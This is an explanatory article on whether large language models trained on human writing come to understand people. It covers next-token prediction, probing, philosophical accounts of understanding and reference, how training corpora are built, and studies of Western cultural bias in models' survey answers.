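# Does training on human text give an AI an understanding of humanity?

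## What the question asks and how a model learns from text

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, called its corpus. People wrote most of that text, and much of it is about other people. The question is whether a model that predicts such writing well has come to understand human beings, including what they believe, what they want and what hurts them. Researchers disagree, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they mean different things by "understand".

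### Predicting the next token

A model processes text as tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the earlier text into each token's vector. For example, the vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both sport and animals, but the animal features can drop away if "baseball" came earlier in the passage. The network uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

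Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log₂ p bits. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and rises steeply as p approaches zero.

In an invented example, a text reads "Maria's father had died that morning. When a neighbour invited her to a party that evening, she said", and the next word is "no". A model that has learned only that someone is answering an invitation might spread its probability evenly over "yes", "no", "thanks" and "maybe", so "no" gets a probability of 0.25 and the penalty is 2 bits. A model that also connects a death in the family with a reluctance to celebrate might give "no" a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 1 bit. After each batch of text, training shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, this favours internal computations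 that improve the model's predictions, and when the text is about people, information about people often helps.

A model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that passages like this one continue with "no" exactly half the time, and count every other continuation as a single alternative. A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.5 then has an average penalty of 1 bit. At 0.25 the average is about 1.21 bits. At 0.9 it is about 1.74 bits, because the penalty is 3.32 bits whenever another word comes. Training therefore pushes the model towards the spread of things people might say, not only the most typical one. But the model learns how often a text that begins this way continues with "no", which may differ from how often bereaved people turn down invitations.

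The penalty also cannot fall to zero. *Know Your Limits* (2025) attributes this to writers being able to continue almost any passage in many ways. It also offers a proof that a model generalises worse if training pushes its penalty below the entropy of its training data, which is the uncertainty inherent in that data. Presumably the model is by then learning the quirks of particular texts.

The same arithmetic also describes compression. With a standard technique called arithmetic coding, a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, as *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) explains, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) shows that minimising the training penalty is the same as minimising the length of the compressed text. Compressing a text means exploiting its regularities, and some of the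 regularities in human writing come from human life. This is a large part of why anyone expects a text predictor to pick up facts about people. But strictly, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes, one should also count the bits needed to store the model's parameters, since nobody can decompress the text without them. This matters because a big enough network could predict its training text very well by having stored it.

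So a fall from 2 bits to 1 doesn't show how the model achieved it. The network may carry something like the idea of grief, or the word "died" may simply raise the odds of "no" some way further on. The ethicist David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote, infers from the training objective that LLMs only join strings of symbols by how likely they are to occur together, and so have no grasp of meaning. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple objective need not produce simple processing. Evolution's objectives amount to "stay alive" and "reproduce", yet animals that evolved under them defend territories and form social bonds.

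The analogy shows only that complex processing could arise. Looking inside the networks gives better evidence. Researchers traced the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that it went from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin, so it used more than the co-occurrence of "Dallas" and "Austin". But this was one prompt about geography, and the tracing method so far works only for some kinds of prompt.

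### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a corpus. In 2026, a leading model's corpus holds much more than text. According to *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI trained its flagship model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, some of them of people, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the audio and video went in as transcripts, captions or other descriptive text, and the model outputs text. The summary also lists people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and examples commissioned from experienced professionals. Earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, generated some of the material.

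Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests with suitable replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more frequent. A third method rewards success at tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety and testing, describes using reinforcement learning to train the company's models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports post-training towards the values in a written constitution and mentions paid workers who contribute by "preference selection".

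A finished assistant of 2026 that responds perceptively to a grieving user may have learned to do so from novels and forum posts, the ratings of paid workers, photographs, or text that an earlier model wrote. Ratings record which of two replies a person liked better, information that ordinary prose does not contain. Experiments on pretrained models, or on models trained only on text, can isolate what human writing contributes. Tests of a commercial assistant can show the result of the whole training process, but they cannot easily show how much each source contributed.

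### Looking inside a model

A model's outputs and its internal activity both provide evidence about what it has learned. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something, such as what a person in a story believes. Researchers look for a representation by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict that information from the model's internal activity.

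Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe for truth that Lennart Bürger and colleagues built in 2024. Bürger's team ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and recorded the activity in its intermediate layers. They then trained a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary through the space of activity patterns, to tell the true statements from the false. The classifier sorted new statements with 94% accuracy using layer 12, after some preliminary processing of the recordings. Later layers separated true and false statements less well. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that a model can output a falsehood even though its middle layers represent the statement as false.

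A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers use steering. They change the internal activity along a chosen direction, such as one a probe has found, and observe how the output changes. If the answers shift as the interpretation predicts, the representation plays some part in producing them. A probe for "this person is in pain" would be weak evidence of understanding if changing that activity never affected what the model wrote.

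### What would count as understanding

People can agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree on whether it understands, so better probes and tests will not settle the matter by themselves. In the review *Machine understanding*, two cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist offer a framework for such disputes (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026). They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask that any claim of understanding specify both. The system might be LLMs as a class, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model and its human user together. The target "humanity" could mean the customs of a society, the way beliefs lead to actions, or one particular patient, and a system might understand one of these and not another.

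Their central example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed distances for particular times. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so it predicts about 19.6 metres for a two-second fall. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores the air friction that affected the distances in the table. Which program understands falling objects better?

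Model-based accounts locate understanding inside the system, in its representations and how it processes them. On these accounts, EQUATION understands more than LOOK-UP despite its lower score, because it represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not. Research on "world models", internal structures that mirror some part of the world, takes the same approach. One team trained a language model on legal sequences of moves in the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its internal activity. Another model predicted taxi routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets, so good prediction does not guarantee a good internal model. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a model-based account that requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link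 to its target and supports reliable prediction. He argues that current systems often understand things by this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because they unify what they have learned only weakly.

On ability-based accounts, a system's understanding consists of what it can do, regardless of its internal workings. A person understands the word "bottle" if she can use it properly in varied contexts. If the test score were the whole of the ability, LOOK-UP would rank first. But a broader test reverses the order, because EQUATION can give the distance after 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, and LOOK-UP can't. Evaluators therefore value novel cases, and a high score means less once developers have trained a system to do well on that test. The weakness of this approach is that any set of tests is finite, and a claim to understand people covers far more cases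 than the tests do.

One can add a requirement about causal history to either account, namely that the model or ability must have come about through the right connection with its target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Anyone who says that the therapist understands only the first Alex is relying on history, because nothing inside the system distinguishes the two. In the falling-objects example, LOOK-UP's table has a direct causal connection to real falls if its entries are real measurements, but only to the falls that were measured.

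Understanding may also require experience. The review takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a girl of 13 hears from her mother that love is something she doesn't know yet. The daughter knows the word, but her mother means that she has not had the experience. On this view, understanding grief may require knowing what grief is like. There is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. Experience might also matter only as a cause of understanding. Even if having loved were the only way to gain an adequate internal model of love, the understanding could consist in the model alone.

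The four accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same system. In another of the review's examples, scientists dispute whether an AI understands anxiety. One points to decoded representations, another to benchmark results, another to the system's training history, and the last to whether it feels anything. They will talk past one another until they say which of these they mean by understanding. Chen and colleagues do not pick one account, but suggest that the choice should depend on the system's purpose. Performance may be what matters for a tool, while people may also care about history and experience in a therapist or companion. Understanding comes in degrees on all four accounts, so the verdict does not have to be yes or no.

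### Four questions in one

The framework concerns what a system grasps about its target, but people who ask whether an AI understands humanity often also want to know what the system will do with what it grasps. The question therefore has four parts. Does the model have concepts of people? Are those concepts about real people? Does the model know people's interests (what makes their lives go better or worse, whether or not they say so)? Do those interests govern what the model does?

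Researchers can investigate whether a model has concepts of people with probes, steering and tests on unfamiliar cases. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that scientists have long asked such questions about animals and infants, who cannot settle the matter by explaining themselves. Finding such concepts in a model would not show that they refer to real people. A reader can have a detailed grasp of a fictional character, and a model that tracks the beliefs of "Maria" may be tracking a pattern in prose. Whether the concepts refer to real people depends mostly on their causal history, and philosophers dispute whether a history that runs through other people's writing is enough. The dispute goes back to John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in a language he does not understand.

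Knowledge of people's interests is narrower still. A census clerk may know a lot about a town's residents but very little about what would be good for them. People's interests can differ from what they say they want, so a model could predict their statements accurately and still be wrong about their welfare.

The last question is about conduct, and answers to the other three do not settle it. A confidence trickster can know his victim's hopes and exploit them, while a smoke alarm protects sleepers without any concept of a person. Evidence has to come from what models do when a person's interests conflict with an instruction or a reward. Post-training bears on this more directly than pretraining because its ratings and rewards act on the model's behaviour, whereas the pretraining penalty depends only on how well the model predicted the next token.

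## What the written record says about people and what it leaves out

Developers choose the text from which a model might learn about people, but most reveal little about that choice. They commonly disclose only a total number of tokens, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which lists its own model's sources one by one. Open projects like this one give the clearest view of what a training corpus contains, though the leading companies may use a different mix of text.

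### What goes into a corpus

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has published the make-up of the training corpus for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens that the team collected and the 5.9 trillion tokens used for pretraining.

| Source | Share of the pool | Share of the final mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
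| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with their formulas | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The web pages come from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web and releases the copies. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion pages. It removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages with no English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Fewer distinct pages were lost than these counts suggest, because a crawler copies the same pages many times. But the language filter limits what a model can learn about people, because it discards whatever they wrote only in Swahili or Korean.

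The team then trained a classifier to score the remaining pages for quality. The examples of good text came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and from collections of requests and replies like those AI assistants handle. The examples of bad text were a sample of web pages. A high score therefore roughly means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. In one illustration of how the team used the scores, it drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the previous model, Olmo 2, took its general web pages from the top 10% by a similar score.

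The balance of topics shifts too. The team trained many small models on different mixes, tested them, and used the results to calculate which mix should score best. That mix contained far more science, technology and software than the web does. A long, angry letter to a sister would probably do badly at both stages, though it may reveal more about how people live than a good tutorial on databases. The team also removed PDFs that tied a named person to medical details, an employer or other private facts, unless they were of a kind meant for the public. This took out 4.9% of the PDFs at that stage. Removing them protects people's privacy, but it also keeps some of the most direct records of their lives from the model.

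After pretraining on this mix, Olmo 3 went through a shorter training stage on 100 billion tokens. The team labels more than half of those tokens synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them. For one part of this data, GPT-4o mini turned discussions from academically oriented Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions.

Some older models were trained on a different mix. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the mix for Falcon: 76% English web pages, 8% web pages in other, mainly European languages, 6% books and 5% conversations, including Reddit threads and YouTube subtitles. Meta reported that the mix for Llama 3 was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These labels describe the kinds of document used but don't identify who wrote them.

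### Who writes

People who cannot read, who are offline, or whose writing AI companies cannot easily collect contribute little to a corpus. The UN's telecommunication agency estimated that about 2.6 billion people, a third of the world's population, were offline in 2023. The datasets researchers assemble are also geographically uneven. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites a Data Provenance Initiative analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, which found that most came from Europe and North America and that creators in Africa and South America accounted for under 0.2%.

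*Which Humans?* (2023), a preprint by Mohammad Atari, Mona Xue and colleagues at Harvard, tested whether this imbalance shows in a model's answers. Psychologists noticed long ago that most of their research subjects came from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, and that people there are unusual by world standards. For example, they are more individualistic and more trusting of strangers. The team suspected that language models had the same problem.

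"Which Humans?" treated GPT, OpenAI's model, as one more country in the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, trust, family, politics and other subjects. The human answers came from the survey's seventh wave, which covered 94,278 people in 65 nations. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question from GPT, roughly the size of a national sample, and kept 262 variables after cleaning the data. For each country, they calculated how closely GPT's answers tracked the average human answers. The match was weaker for countries more culturally distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries that had a measure of that distance. It was stronger for countries with more internet use (0.69), higher human development (0.85) and higher income per head (0.85), so wealth predicted the match better than cultural distance did.

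Two further tasks tested habits of thought. In one, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that belong together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies choose by category more often, and GPT's choices came closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, the researchers asked GPT how an average person might complete sentences that begin "I am". It mostly gave personal characteristics, whereas people in many societies would more often name family ties and social roles.

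GPT's answers also differed from those of a typical Westerner. When the researchers reduced the survey answers to their main dimensions of variation, GPT was an outlier among human populations on two of them. "Most like the West" therefore means that GPT's answers were closer to those of Western populations than to any others, though they may still not have been very close.

Later work supports the direction of this result more than its precision. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in an interview for *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that little changed. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put moral questions to a model in many languages and again found the best match with WEIRD countries.

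Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) report the most careful check in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They asked 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers ten survey questions and tried to place each model on a standard map of world cultures. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half, where the earlier work had put GPT.

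They also measured how much of each answer was noise. For every model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when it repeats the same prompt, σ_prompt the spread when the wording changes, and σ_culture the spread between the average answers of different models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. A friendlier or more combative prompt could move a model 2.4 units across the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Anyone who reports that a certain model "is Swedish" is therefore reading too much into the data. The shared lean survives this criticism, because σ_culture measures how far the models differ from one another. Models that all gave nearly the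 same Western answers would produce high ratios too.

Nobody has shown what causes the lean. Atari and colleagues thought the training data was the most likely source. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that this is the whole explanation, since three Chinese Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese text landed in the same half of the map, and an Arabic-targeted model, AceGPT, refused so many questions that it couldn't be placed. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek also favour the United States. But these results don't settle the question, because a Chinese developer can still use a lot of English text, AceGPT got its Arabic emphasis in post-training, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English. Human ratings in post-training might also add to the lean or even produce it. To separate these causes, someone would have to train otherwise identical models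 on different corpora.

Collecting text from more countries would help less than one might hope, because the people who write most are not typical of their countries. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 2005 to 2022 and found that more educated people are culturally closer to WEIRD countries. If they also write more of what ends up online, as seems likely, a corpus drawn equally from every country would still lean toward WEIRD cultures. Within the United States, according to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with opinion polls and found that the models represented people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers worst.

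### Which events people write down

Even if everyone wrote equally often, their writing would give a distorted account of life, because people mostly record what seems worth mentioning. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013. In the text they counted, "murdered" appeared far more often than "blinked" or "exhaled".

The number of times a kind of event appears in text is the number of times it happens multiplied by the average number of mentions each occurrence gets. Imagine a town of 50,000 people who all eat dinner every evening, or about 18 million dinners a year, and where two people are murdered that year. If one dinner in 100,000 gets a mention and each murder gets 500, the town's written record will contain about 180 mentions of dinner and 1,000 of murder. A model trained on that record learns how often the townspeople write about murder, but it would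 also need to learn what they don't write about to work out how they spend their evenings.

The same bias affects subtler matters. An advice forum about marriage attracts people whose marriages are in trouble, and few couples post about a pleasant, uneventful week. A model could therefore overestimate how often a husband who comes home late is having an affair. Census tables, medical handbooks and encyclopaedias help correct this by stating how common things are. Writers also reveal what is normal by remarking on exceptions. Someone who complains that a colleague "was late again" shows that people expect punctuality, and a shopper mentions that the bananas were green because bananas are usually yellow. So a model can recover some of the missing routine if it learns when people mention things as well as what they mention.

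### What people seldom put into words

Some knowledge rarely gets into writing because people cannot easily state it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and nobody learns to ride by reading it. Similarly, nurses who can turn a patient without hurting him and parents who can tell a hungry cry from a tired one can write that they did it and perhaps offer some tips, but they would find it hard to explain how. Text also tends to leave out how things look and feel, though it captures more of this than one might expect.

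Writing also loses tone of voice. "I'm fine" can be a report, a reproach or a plea, and a listener can usually tell which from how it is said. A subtitle or transcript records only the words. Novelists partly make up for this by writing that a character spoke flatly or looked away, so a model may learn more about tone from fiction than from records of real conversation. But novelists describe tone when it matters to the story, so reporting bias applies here too.

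People also leave out what they assume their listeners know. In a 2025 talk called *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, the linguist Emily Bender gives an example in which one person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other answers "Yes". The first takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and the other objects that he never said so. The first speaker inferred the advice from shared knowledge about rain and a guess at why the other had answered as he did. Bender concludes that the meaning is not in the text, because people use words as clues to what someone intends. Even if her account of conversation is right, a learner might still work out much of the shared knowledge behind such clues from millions of them, together with what people did next.

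### Contempt in the written record

The record also contains what people have written against each other. Bender defines dehumanisation as failing to perceive another person as fully human, acting or speaking in a way that expresses this failure, or the experience of being perceived or treated this way. By "fully human" she means having all human rights, having as much of an inner life and point of view as anyone else, and being welcome as one's full self. She argues that developers who do not actively curate their data will collect datasets that represent dehumanising ideologies such as white supremacy. In her talk, she does not measure how much of this text a corpus contains.

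A large corpus can include defences of slavery, wartime propaganda that compares a people to vermin, and forum posts that do the same today. It can also include memoirs by people those writers despised, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and histories that quote the propaganda to condemn it. Some writers use "human" for every member of the species and others only for their own kind. A model learns both uses because each helps it predict some passages, and the pretraining penalty doesn't depend on which use is right. Blocklists can exclude whole sites, and filtering by quality score probably lowers the share of crude abuse. But a fluent racist treatise looks a lot like a helpful explanation, so it might well pass the filter.

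Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, found traces of such attitudes in models' answers. They gave World Values Survey questions to five older models and used other models to judge whether the answers conflicted with human-rights charters. Human checkers found these judgements 91% accurate. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were less WEIRD, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Some models' answers endorsed the statement that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man", which denies someone full standing because of one trait. The differences are small, and the models also had different post-training, so the result cannot show what their training text contributed. Still, it is a reminder that text from more societies would add those societies' prejudices as well as their missing perspectives, just as Western text has added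 Western prejudices.

### Learning who says what

A model can learn a prejudice without adopting it. To predict text well, it has to tell authors apart, because a slur may be likely after the opening lines of a racist pamphlet and very unlikely after those of a hospital leaflet. The Western lean in its survey answers might then belong only to its default persona, the character it plays unless asked for another. If so, a user could correct the lean by naming the population the model should represent.

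Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country works in part. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared GPT-5's survey answers with those of people in six countries, first without any instructions about culture and then after telling it to answer as an average person from each country. Smaller numbers mean a closer match.

| Country | Distance with no country named | Distance when told to answer as that country |
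|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 83 |
| India | 187 | 128 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 |
| France | 205 | 159 |
| China | 237 | 181 |
| Japan | 255 | 253 |

Telling GPT-5 to answer as someone from another country brought it closer to India, France and China, but made almost no difference for Iran and Japan. It never came as close to the named country as it already was to the United States without the instruction. Oddly, GPT-5 came within 84 of China when told to answer as an Iranian, much closer than when told to answer as a Chinese person, and the French persona brought it nearer to the United States. By contrast, the older GPT-4 was nearest to Iran and furthest from the United States by default, and naming China took it further from China.

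*LLMs and Cultural Values*, a larger test with similar results, put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Naming a country brought the models' answers closer to that country's than asking in its language did, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. But the table shows Japan far from GPT-5, so how close a country appears presumably depends a good deal on the questions and the measure.

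Language can matter more on particular subjects. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, when the same case of depression was presented in English rather than Chinese, models rated it as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. People show a similar difference.

A model may also reproduce a stereotype of the people it is supposed to represent. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini and compared 840 responses with survey data from ten countries. The responses were on average too individualistic, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan they were not individualistic enough, which the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes that no longer match Japanese survey answers. A learner that knew Japan mainly through foreigners' descriptions might well make this mistake.

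Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more pessimistic in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked five models to answer 180 questions as people from 15 countries would. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. When software optimised the prompts using real survey answers, the models' answers were still nearly twice as far. On these figures, a researcher would learn more about what Nigerians think by asking Indonesians than by asking a model. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, which tend to be closer together than individual answers.

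A prompt can describe a person's values as well as name a country. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used real survey respondents' answers to some questions to write a short description of each person's values. They then asked recent models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, to answer other questions as that person. For most combinations of model and country, averaging the responses for many such people predicted the country's answers better than naming the country did. The gains were largest for populations that training data tends to under-represent, such as Ghana's.

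This suggests that the models can predict fairly well how a person with given values will answer a further question, but are worse at estimating how many Ghanaians hold which values. The researchers had to get those proportions from the survey, whose staff mostly collect answers by visiting people at home. Even then, the models' answers varied much less than real people's do, as if nearly everyone in a country agreed. Abels and colleagues corrected this with a calculation that widens the spread of answers without changing the average. They warn that a good prediction for a population does not imply a good one for any individual in it.

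## Whether a model's words are about real people and things

A model can predict how Ghanaians will answer a survey even if, as some philosophers think, its word "Ghanaians" is not about anyone. If a model writes "A person has fainted in the lift", a reader may take "person" to be about a human being and call for help, but readers can also find meaning where there is none. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing about Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician. A friend who sends the same sentence in a text message has said something about Peano, although it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Philosophers say that the friend's word "Peano" refers to the mathematician and that the ants' pattern refers to nothing.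 They disagree about whether a model's output is more like the friend's message or the ants' tracks.

### Why the words might be empty

In his Chinese room argument, published in 1980, John Searle imagined sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He can't read Chinese. People outside pass him notes in Chinese, and he matches the shapes against the rule book and copies out the characters listed there. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote his replies. If someone asks how long a person can live without water, he sends back the correct answer without knowing that the question was about people. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

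The argument depends on the premise that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing in the room does. Critics deny this because the man is only one part of the system, just as a neuron is only one part of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. But critics can reply that he would then be running a system that understands Chinese, even though he does not. Critics also proposed adding a camera and robot arms, but Searle replied that the camera's signals would only bring the man more symbols. If he was right, no program could give a computer understanding, whatever its inputs.

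Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is the narrower question of how the symbols inside a machine could mean something without a human to interpret them, whether or not the machine understands anything. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition would lead her to more Chinese words, never to the things they name. An English dictionary is circular in the same way. For example, it might define "person" as "a human being", "human being" as "a man, woman or child", and "man" as "an adult male person". The premise is that symbols connected only to other symbols never become connected to things. Harnad thought the problem could be solved by connecting some of the symbols to the perception of what they name.

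His argument was about an older kind of AI program that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. LLMs compute with vectors instead, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a similar problem arises for them. If the vector for "person" summarises how the word occurs among other words, the model still seems to be in the position of someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary alone.

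In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a language model cannot learn meaning from text alone. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It may have learned that "coconut" often comes near "tree", but it has no idea that either word stands for anything. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Their premise is that a learner who receives only the expressions cannot work out what the speakers intend.

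They also predicted that the octopus would fail when one of the islanders asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that LLMs often answer questions like this plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. Intuitively, even that octopus might give perfect first-aid advice without knowing that there are people. How much an ideal learner could infer from the signals is a separate, partly mathematical question, and answering it would not settle whether the octopus's own signals refer to anything.

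### Meaning from relations among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question the premise behind the dictionary example. They argue for a conceptual-role account, in which much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. "Person" would mean what it does partly because a person has parents, can make a promise, and can be hurt by an insult. On this view, nobody can rule out meaning in an LLM from its training data or objective alone, without examining how the model's internal states relate to one another.

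Some words clearly work like this. "And" refers to no object, and a speaker understands it by knowing which conclusions follow from sentences that contain it. "Bachelor" depends heavily on "unmarried" and "male". The relations among words can also mirror relations among things. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study by Bastien Liétard and colleagues, who found that language models' representations of cities and countries carried some information about where the places are and which countries share a border. The models did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. So a text-trained model need not be like someone going round a dictionary at random, because the world partly determines how words relate to each other.

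But words can be just as richly related when their subject does not exist. Fantasy novels and the forums devoted to them relate "elf" to forests, archery, long life and a dislike of dwarves, and they may contain more about elves than the whole web contains about some real peoples. If relations among concepts were enough for reference, "elf" should refer at least as well as the names of those peoples do. It doesn't help that the corpus also describes elves as imaginary and people as real, because "real" is one more word that something has to connect with reality. Similarly, the distances between towns on a map might fit the actual country and its mirror image equally well, so the distances alone cannot make it a map of one rather than the other.

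Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, since they argue that a word can have meaning without reference. Conceptual role may explain much of how a model comes to use "person" competently, but it does not explain what would make the word refer to the woman who fainted in the lift.

### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen look outside the model for what connects its words to real people and things, drawing on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose all Luke has heard about Peano is one false sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and he repeats it in a text message. His message is false, so it must be about Peano. If the name referred to whoever fitted Luke's description, it would refer to Gödel, the only person who fits it, and the message would be true. Saul Kripke explained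 cases like this by the history of the name. People called a certain man Peano, others picked up the name from them, and it eventually reached Luke.

Hilary Putnam extended the idea to general words. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but when one of them points to an elm and says "That's a beech", he has said something false about beeches. His word refers to beeches because other people in his community use it for them, and some of those people can tell the trees apart.

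This directly answers the dictionary and octopus arguments. People wrote the words in a model's training text, and they were already using those words to talk about things, so the words are more than bare shapes. The word "person" in that text comes at the end of many chains of use that began with actual people. If the model joins those chains by training on the text, its word "person" is about people too, even if the model has never met a person and gets many facts about people wrong.

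A variation on another of Putnam's examples shows that the connection between a model's words and real things lies outside the model. The inhabitants of a distant planet look and act like humans but have a different biochemistry, and by coincidence they have written the same internet as ours, letter for letter. A company there trains a model on it and ends up with exactly the same parameters as a model on Earth. On the externalist account, the Earth model's word "human" refers to us and the other model's refers to them, but no probe could find the difference because the parameters are the same. This causal-historical account therefore allows a text-trained model's words to refer to real things, but whether they do cannot affect what the model writes.

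It also depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that it does, but chatbots' fairly ordinary way of conversing is some evidence for it. Membership may also require drawing the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", and relations between words are what a language model is best placed to learn.

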